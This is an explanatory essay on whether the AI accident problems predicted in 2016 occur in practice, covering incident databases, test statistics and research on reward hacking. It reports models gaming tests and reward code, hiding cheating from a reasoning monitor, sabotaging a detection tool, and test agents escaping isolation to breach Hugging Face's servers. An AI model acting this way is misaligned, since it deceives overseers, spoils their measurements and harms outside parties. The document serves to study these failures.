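# Whether the predicted accident problems of machine learning arise in practice, and how experts form their views on them

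## What accidents did researchers predict in 2016, and on what grounds?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its rules from examples or trial and error, instead of following rules that engineers wrote. An accident is harmful behaviour that the system's designers did not intend. In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain (a machine learning group at Google), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They listed five problems that could lead to accidents and predicted that these problems would matter more as systems became more capable and acted with less human control.

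"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out intentional harm, such as an attacker fooling a face recognition system (a security failure) or a criminal training a program to break into websites (misuse). The paper supported work on both, and on privacy, fairness and the economic effects of AI, but treated them as separate subjects.

### How a system learns

Engineers who build a machine learning system need a numerical measure of its performance, which they call an objective function. Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, gave examples in a conversation that Conn published for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation (*Transcript*, 2016). For a speech recogniser, the measure might be the share of words it gets wrong. For a program that plays the board game Go, it is the probability of winning.

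Supervised learning is the simpler way to train a program. Engineers collect examples with the right answers attached, such as recordings with their transcripts. The program produces an answer for each example, and a mathematical procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal values to reduce its errors. After many adjustments, the engineers test the program on examples it was not trained on.

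Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a system that takes actions in an environment, or through tools, over many steps. A reward function scores the agent's behavior, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Nobody shows the agent the right action at each step, so it has to try different actions, some of which will turn out badly.

In both cases the designer has to express a goal as a number. A computer cannot calculate whether an office is clean, so the designer picks a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the amount of dirt a camera can see. Training improves the system's score on the proxy, but this achieves more of what the designer wanted only as long as the two are correlated.

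### The five problems

Amodei and his co-authors sorted the problems by cause: a wrong objective, a right objective that is impractical to check, or a fault in the learning even though the objective is right. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

A wrong objective leads to harm however well the system learns, and more data will not correct the objective. One such harm is a negative side effect, in which the system damages something its objective does not mention while pursuing that objective. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything in an office that the robot could damage.

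A general penalty for changing the room is harder to design than it looks, as the paper shows. If the robot loses points in proportion to how far the room is from its starting state, it gains by stopping people from changing anything too. The paper next suggests comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can be harmful, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

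The other form is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose. A robot that earns reward when it sees no mess can switch off its vision or cover the mess with something opaque, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans can make new ones. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traced such behaviour to several causes, including sensors that show only part of the room and bugs in the software that calculates the reward. It also cited Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Under ordinary conditions, the amount of bleach a robot uses may track how much it cleans, but if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

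Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system well when checking each of its outputs takes too much time or is too difficult. The designer knows the right objective, or at least knows whom to ask. The cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray mobile phone, and it could get every case right by asking everybody in the office about every object. In Conn's transcript, Amodei remarks that no one would buy such a robot. The robot therefore has to learn from occasional answers and fill the gaps with signals that are easier to get, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. Relying on these proxies brings back the risks of side effects and reward hacking.

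The remaining two problems arise when the objective is right but the system has learned too little or from the wrong data. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without doing serious or irreversible harm. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers who train robot helicopters can program them to climb whenever they come too close to the ground. Such rules work when the dangers are few and known in advance, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says engineers are unlikely to be able to write one for every possible failure of an agent that runs a power grid.

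Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. A robot that learned to clean factory floors may use chemicals that are far too harsh for an office. The system learns from one distribution, *p*₀, and then has to work on a different one, *p*\*. The researchers wanted it to perform well on *p*\* often, and to recognise when it is performing badly.

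Engineers have a standard correction for cases where only the mix of inputs *x* changes and the relation between inputs and right answers *y* stays the same, so that *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*). They weight each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). However, they cannot test the assumption that the relation stays the same, and if it is false, the system may fail without any sign of a problem. The correction also becomes unreliable when the two distributions are far apart, which is when it would be most useful.

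### The argument that the problems would grow

The paper's prediction can be set out in five steps:

1. Designers cannot write down everything they want, check everything a system does, or train it on every situation it will meet.
2. These gaps have general causes, so the failures will recur in many different systems and are not just slips by individual engineers.
3. Three trends are under way: the rise of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy.
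4. Each trend makes the failures more likely, or harder for people to correct.
5. The problems will therefore become more important.

The first step of the argument needs little defence because it describes the ordinary limits of engineering. The authors had some evidence that the failures recur. Researchers had once used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by mutation and selection, to design a circuit that keeps time. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer. Game-playing agents had found glitches that let them win. Some of the authors had trained speech recognisers on clean recordings and seen them fail on noisy ones while assigning high confidence to their wrong answers.

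These failures were actually observed, and several occurred without anyone trying to produce one. But they are few, and they did little harm. For negative side effects and scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" relies on reasoning and an imaginary robot instead of observed failures. The most harmful real case comes from Conn's published interview with Amodei, who recalled that Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He attributed this partly to training data made up largely of white faces, which makes it a case of distributional shift in a product the public was using.

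The three trends were partly visible in 2016, but the claim that they would continue was a forecast. Programs trained with reinforcement learning had just mastered video games and Go, and Amodei mentioned that Google was using the technique to control power in its data centres.

Amodei and colleagues relied almost wholly on judgement when they linked these trends to worse accidents. They argued that reward hacking resembles software bugs. Longer programs contain more bugs, so a more complex agent, with more strategies open to it, should have more ways to exploit its reward function. They also reasoned that a person can disregard a bad recommendation, whereas an autonomous machine that controls an industrial process may do damage before anyone can step in. Both arguments are plausible, but they did not compare simple systems with complex ones to see whether failures became more frequent. They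 called each trend a "possible amplifier" and gave neither probabilities nor dates.

They also thought these problems might have received so little study because existing systems were simple. That may well be right, but if so, a shortage of cases in 2016 was not evidence against the prediction, which could be tested only on later systems.

The prediction also depends on whether more capable systems get better at working out what people want. If they do, this would reduce some of the risks while the three trends increased others. The paper does not estimate which effect would be larger. Amodei said in the interview that he hoped machines would one day have more common sense.

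In a post on Google's research blog, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". The paper itself calls small accidents a very concrete threat, because machine learning might soon control industrial and medical systems, and calls the risk of larger accidents harder to gauge.

### Superintelligence and the sceptics

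Public debate at the time focused on a far more dramatic danger. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a machine much more intelligent than any human could bring disaster on humanity by pursuing a badly chosen goal. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argued that accidents could be discussed productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to needlessly speculative discussions that lacked precision.

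Amodei did not reject Bostrom's concern, and called his disagreement with people who worried about the distant future "more tactical". He thought that if an extremely powerful system suffered from reward hacking or side effects, the result could look like what Bostrom described. But he preferred problems that researchers could test on existing systems, where they could soon find out by experiment if they were wrong.

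The critics the paper cites include Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), Davis objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity with practically no upper limit, and assumes that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. He also doubted that teaching a machine ethics would be especially hard. He argued that a machine that could manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, and he saw no reason why engineers couldn't then get it to follow that morality.

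This last point bears on the 2016 list too, because it implies that greater capability would solve part of the problem. But the paper's account of training suggests that a system's behavior depends on what its training rewarded, so a system might represent a rule correctly while its objective gives it no reason to follow it. Nobody could settle that dispute in 2016, because no machine understood people well enough to test it. Davis accepted that general artificial intelligence was potentially dangerous. He wanted off switches that a machine could not block, and conventional, well-understood programs to control power grids and nuclear weapons.

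Other researchers thought the worry premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told a conference in March 2016 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng argued that almost all the economic and social value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, which depends on a limited supply of labelled data. He was writing about threats to humanity, not smaller accidents such as broken vases. Still, if he was right about where the value lay, part of the accident prediction depended on a technique that had little commercial use at the time.

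Conn watched all four White House symposia on AI research that summer and noticed how often speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, when they expected superintelligence. He presented the answers in MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016). According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, 41 per cent of those he asked. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 67.5 per cent said it would take more than 25 years, and a quarter said it would never happen.

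Those answers were about timing, and people who expect a distant date can still be concerned. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had answered "more than 25 years", yet he co-wrote the reply to Etzioni, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). Dafoe and Russell argued that the danger lay in deploying a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, since the results might be unpredictable and irreversible.

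The 2016 list was better received than Bostrom's book, even among sceptics. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) acknowledged that many machine learning researchers wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet, and the list gave them experiments to run. Etzioni told MIT Technology Review that the list came from "the right people asking the right questions", but that "time will tell" about the answers.

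Have the five problems since appeared in systems that nobody had designed to fail? And how could anyone in 2016 have judged whether they would, with only a handful of mostly harmless cases as evidence?

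## What would show that a predicted problem has arisen in practice?

Some cases support the 2016 prediction much more strongly than others, as an invented example can show. A hospital uses a machine learning program to schedule appointments, and its engineers reward the program for keeping the waiting list short. This can lead to reward hacking, because the program can shorten the list by removing patients no doctor has seen.

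### Five grades of evidence

| Grade, from weakest to strongest | Invented example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Thought experiment | An engineer points out that the program could delete patients from the list. | The failure is conceivable, though a real program may never hit on it. |
| Constructed demonstration | Researchers build a simulated hospital with an unguarded delete command, and the program learns to use it. | Existing training methods can produce the failure when conditions favour it. |
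| Unprompted occurrence in training or testing | Engineers train the real program on old records and find it marking patients as "declined". | The failure can arise in ordinary work, without anyone setting it up. |
| Occurrence in use without harm | In a working hospital the program removes 40 patients, and a clerk restores them that afternoon. | Checks before release did not stop the failure. |
| Occurrence in use with harm | Nobody notices the removals, and one patient starts cancer treatment four months late. | Later safeguards failed too, and people can get hurt. |

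The grades rank failures by how close they came to hurting somebody, not by how common they are. One late treatment shows that the failure happened once, but the hospital might schedule millions more appointments without it happening again.

The cause of a higher-graded case can also be less well documented. Engineers who catch the program marking patients as "declined" can change its reward, retrain it and see whether the behaviour stops. Readers of a newspaper report about a delayed treatment can rarely run that test, so a harmful case is strong evidence for the prediction only if investigators have worked out how the failure happened.

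*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that laws and databases set their thresholds at different grades. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The law excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out, which roughly separates constructed demonstrations from unprompted occurrences. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which are mainly harms that have already happened, so the 40 restored patients would probably not count. Sidhu and colleagues add that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, although mature high-risk industries collect them. Failures in use that hurt nobody therefore probably go unrecorded more often than harmful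 ones.

### Definitions that stretch

An objective covers very few things, so people can call almost any failure a negative side effect. If a driverless car hits a cyclist because its cameras failed to detect the cyclist, someone can still say that the car's objective left out cyclists, even though a better objective would not have helped.

A stricter test is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if the system had perceived everything correctly and pursued its objective perfectly. The robot in the 2016 paper would still break the vase, because its objective gives no reward for going round it. A car whose objective penalises collisions would have braked. This test reserves the term for harm caused by a wrong objective, as Amodei and his co-authors intended. Outsiders will find it hard to apply, because they often know neither what the system perceived nor what its engineers rewarded.

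Some critics deliberately broaden the term "side effects". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) uses it to discuss the low pay of people who label training data and the environmental harm from computing. These harms are real, but they come from how companies build AI and would exist even if every objective were right. Counting them would make the prediction look successful without testing it.

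### Mixed causes

Suppose the hospital's patient does start treatment late. The program removed her from the list, the engineers chose a reward that favoured removals, and a manager had cancelled the weekly check that would have caught the mistake. An investigator could stress any of these causes. Raji and Dobbe point out that, after fatal crashes of Uber and Tesla cars, American investigators stressed safety culture and over-reliance on automation.

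Recent studies that sort incidents by cause differ widely on how often the technology is to blame. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children and attributed 779 to human, organisational and deployment failures, 297 to misuse, and only 196 to the model or another technical fault. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers 150 failures in working systems that combine several AI components. Of these, 38 began in document retrieval, 31 in text generation, 29 in tool use and 28 in coordination between the components.

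The choice of cases probably explains much of this difference. The researchers took the 150 failures from the issue trackers and post-mortems of open-source projects and from anonymised company reports, and accepted only failures with a documented root cause. Engineers write such documents to find out what to repair, so they naturally name a component.

Whether an incident counts as a predicted problem also depends on the categories used. In 2023 the messaging company Snap put a chatbot called My AI into an app that many minors used, and it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* classed this mainly as a violation of the norms of its setting, not as a defect in the model. Someone else might call it distributional shift if the model had learned mostly from adults' conversations, or a wrong objective if nobody had rewarded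 it for taking age into account.

Other schemes classify incidents differently. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) attributes 179 of 214 incidents to "trait misalignment", where the traits include being fast or imaginative. For *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025), reviewers took 133 incidents from a public database, covering late May to mid-November 2025. They found a category for every incident, including 81 classed as misuse, 36 as unreliable outputs and 7 as supply-chain failures. But if a scheme has a category for any possible incident, no incident could show it to be wrong.

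None of these schemes sorts incidents by the five problems of 2016, so their totals cannot show how many accidents involved reward hacking or weak oversight. About 60 per cent of those 133 "AI incidents" were misuse, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set aside, so they have no bearing on its prediction.

Coders also disagree when they use the same scheme. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was very small and the ratings did not concern causes, but causes are often no easier to judge from a news report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that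 made offensive remarks about minorities. A database entry attributed the remarks to "distributional bias", which explains little about what went wrong.

### Where the recorded cases come from

Researchers commonly use three public collections, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group them by incident. The database accepts alleged harms and near harms. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents there in spring 2026. They found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so what it contains depends heavily on what a few people read.

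The database's latest identifier at the end of July was 1618, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), but this is not an exact count of incidents. In March the database had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A noticeable group of the 148 identifiers added between May and July concerned Kosovo. Atherton explains that he had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and then searched for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

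The second collection is the AIAAIC repository (short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies"). It also relies on news and trade media and on public submissions that editors review. Its scope is wider and includes job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. It defines an incident as an event that becomes public, which excludes failures that a company keeps to itself. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that the repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, a count now more than two years old.

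The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the largest collection, which is automated. Software gathers clusters of news articles, and a language model labels each event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. In mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined. In spring, when Mengesha and colleagues separated the two, hazards made up 5,312 of 14,530 entries. The monitor can count one accident several times, because articles about the same accident may enter as separate events if they appear more than four days apart. Its hazards include a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and the promises Anthropic and OpenAI made in September to slow down their development of AI.

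For a harm to appear in any of these collections, someone must detect it, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it. The report must then reach the database and be accepted as within scope. If only half the cases that reached each of these six steps passed it, one in 64 would be included. Mengesha and colleagues expect dramatic, English-language cases with vocal victims to be included most easily. A credit-scoring model that quietly lowers scores for people in certain postcodes, in a country where few people speak English, will probably never appear.

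Many failures may go uncounted because nobody detects them. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, examined 36 publicly verifiable failures of systems in use and classed 53 per cent as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. This is one researcher's small sample, and it includes only failures that came to light, so it cannot show how many never do.

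### Missing denominators

The number of recorded incidents depends on how often people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and what share of the harms reaches the record:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share recorded

Only the middle term shows whether systems have become more dangerous to use, and companies seldom publish how often their systems are used. Driverless taxis are a partial exception. Mengesha and colleagues cite a February 2026 post in which the operator Waymo announced that its cars had driven over 200 million miles.

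The number of recorded incidents can rise without AI becoming less safe, because people use it more or journalists cover more of its failures. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) takes the rise in incidents as a sign that deployment is outrunning safety work, citing Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. That may be right, but the count would also have grown 2.4-fold if use had grown 2.4-fold and each use had stayed as safe. A constant reporting bias would not change the ratio between years, but there is little reason to think that attention to AI stayed constant. The OECD remarks that incidents seem to be getting more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news.

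Mengesha and colleagues worked through a case in which the count and the rate moved in opposite directions. They estimated how many times American users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Estimated conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
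| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

On these figures, the chatbots became safer per conversation, but the total number of harmful conversations grew. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. When the researchers allowed for the uncertainty, they gave a weight of 59 per cent to harm per conversation falling while use grew and 10 per cent to both rising, and left the rest unclassified. Even so, the sixfold rise in database entries would have been a very poor guide to how harm had changed.

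A proper test of the 2016 prediction would compare the failure rates of simpler and more advanced systems doing similar work. The incident databases can supply cases for such a study but not failure rates.

### What a clean test record shows

Developers can count their own tests, so there the denominator is known. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which such a record would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

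(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which is known as the "rule of three".

After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent. At that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail 10,000 times daily. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but these tests do not establish that. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would have about a 97 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests, and would still fail about 100 times a day in use.

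The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 2 per cent of real requests are of a kind that nobody thought to test, and the system fails on half of them. Its failure rate in use is then at least 1 per cent, and running more of the same tests will not reveal this. Sidhu and colleagues make the general point that assessments before release cover the failures people anticipate, while use also brings attacks and purposes that nobody foresaw. This is another case of distributional shift, which here affects the safety test as well as the system.

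Repetition also weakens the bound. If the 300 tests are 30 situations, each worded ten ways, and the system always treats the ten wordings alike, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound rises to about 10 per cent. If the testers notice only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If a supplier changes the model after the tests, the old result may no longer apply.

To show that a failure is rare in practice, a company would need to check a random sample of real uses with a method known to catch that failure, and publish how many it checked. For a system with a million uses a day, it would take about three million checks that find no failures to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one a day.

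## Has reward hacking appeared outside constructed tests?

Reward hacking has the longest record of the five problems. One of the best-known cases dates from December 2016, six months after the list appeared. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that OpenAI had trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them again and again. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

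The score came with the game and looked like a reasonable proxy for racing well. Nobody had set up the game to produce this behavior. On the earlier scale of evidence, this was an unprompted occurrence in training, and it hurt nobody.

*Specification gaming* (2020), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, draws on a list of about 60 such cases. In one, engineers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, and the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, people watched a simulated hand through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, treats the list as a sign that badly specified proxies are a recurring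 cause of failure in more than one field. That is fair, but the list, like the incident databases, doesn't show how often such failures occur.

Joar Skalse and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call an agent's rule for choosing actions a policy, π. Write *P*(π) for the proxy reward an agent can expect from following that policy, and *T*(π) for the true reward, which measures what the designer wanted. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies for which

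*P*(π₂) > *P*(π₁) but *T*(π₂) < *T*(π₁)

In CoastRunners, π₁ could be racing to the finish and π₂ circling in the lagoon. Skalse and his co-authors proved that almost every proxy is hackable if the agent can choose any policy, including those that pick actions partly at random. The exceptions are proxies that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, and cases where one of the two rewards stays the same whatever the agent does. Safer proxies can exist if the agent can choose from only a limited number of policies. The theorem supports the 2016 claim that reward hacking has a general cause. However, it only shows that a harmful policy with a better score exists, and training may never find it.

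### Optimising a proxy too hard

Writing summaries has no built-in score, as a game does, so engineers who train a language model to do it also train a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people would prefer. They use its prediction as the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a system optimizes such a proxy for human preferences too strongly.

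"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model in place of human judges, because the experiment needed the true reward at every stage and asking people each time would have cost too much. It trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels, selected answers that the small models scored highly, and checked how the large model scored them.

Their simplest method of selection was best-of-*n*. The language model writes *n* answers to a question, and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The larger *n* is, the harder the system is optimising the proxy. To measure how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary output, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root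 of this divergence, the true reward closely followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here *a* is the rate at which true quality improves at first, and *b* reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that rate. The curve starts at zero, which is the quality of the model's unselected answers. Its slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*.

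With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5, and at *d* = 10 the selected answers are no better than the unselected ones. The true reward is 1.6 at both *d* = 2 and *d* = 8, but the proxy score is higher at *d* = 8, so an engineer who saw only the proxy would think the system was still improving.

These values of *a* and *b* were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. To reach *d* = 5 with best-of-*n*, a model would have to write about 200 billion answers to each question. Reinforcement learning can move a model that far with much less computation, and Gao and his co-authors fitted a related curve for it, *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*).

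The experiment was constructed, and its "true" reward was the output of a model. Larger reward models and more training data also delayed the decline, so proxies do not all fail at the same point. But similar damage has appeared in ordinary research. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write stories, with automated verdicts as the reward. The model's repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 under an existing training method, and one story had a string of stray symbols mid-sentence. A revised method brought the score down to 7.52, which suggests that better-designed rewards can remove some of the problem.

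### Language models that cheat on their tasks

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of the first careful experiments on reward hacking in language models, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour, such as flattering users and, later, altering a checklist. In the last task, the model could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14 per cent), and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model without the earlier training never edited the code in 100,000 trials.

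This was a constructed demonstration, so the low rate is of little use for judging products. But it shows that a model that learns to game its reward in small ways can go on to do so in more serious ways that its training never rewarded.

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a case of reward hacking that nobody had set up (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*). They were training a model to write software and rewarding it when its code passed automatic tests. The model learned to make the tests stop early or skip themselves, so that they counted as passed even though the code did not work. The researchers caught this by having another model read its written reasoning. This monitor found 95 per cent of the hacks, while one that saw only the model's actions found 60 per cent. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model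 kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A low rate of detected cheating may therefore mean that the cheating has become harder to see.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, found similar behaviour in finished models. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), it described how OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, altered the timer that measured its speed. METR detected reward hacking in 39 of o3's 128 runs (30 per cent) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 per cent) on a broader set of software tasks. It thought the gap arose mainly because the research tasks let the model see the code that scored it.

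Task difficulty also matters. Gui had not planned to study cheating when he began the work reported in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). He was preparing tasks to train and test coding agents. He chose 20 hard tasks from three open-source projects, including Linux, and ran each model three times on each task. He had removed later versions of the software and blocked internet access, so there was no finished solution to find. Nearly every model searched for one anyway, usually after a legitimate attempt had stalled. Such searches were rare on easy problems.

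Gui counts attempts, none of which could succeed, and some of them may have been innocent. His most serious category includes listing the libraries installed on the computer, which an engineer might do for ordinary reasons. He thinks the models picked up the habit in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. This explanation is consistent with Baker's case, but Gui did not train any models to test it.

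Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat on code makes a model worse in other ways in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about certain hacks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because those hacks would work on them. The tasks were real, but the researchers had made the hacks easier to discover. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to passing code checks.

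The most quoted result comes from a single test, in which researchers asked the model to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking. In 12 per cent of runs, it tried to sabotage the tool by making it less effective. The figure applies to an experimental model doing one kind of safety work, and does not measure how often Anthropic's products sabotage tasks.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the main finding with a different model, Meta's Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect, and gave it hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so nearly every time by the end of training, and its scores for misbehaviour elsewhere rose. There was no such rise in the runs where it never learned to cheat.

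When the training instructions said that reward hacking was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. Anthropic had found the same. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from such instructions. Cheating has therefore led to other misconduct in more than one laboratory, but it is still unclear how reliably developers can prevent this.

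### A measurement that cheating spoiled

Reward hacking makes test results hard to interpret, even when it damages nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR found cheating in 16 per cent of successful runs on its hardest tasks, according to Secure AI Now's newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

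The problem became much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

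The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, on the lowest figure, is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The highest figure is about 24 times as large and well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure.

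None of the three methods is clearly right. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

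### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, reward hacking during a test by OpenAI contributed to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, using a collection of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some got round both restrictions and began to exchange messages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of private data.

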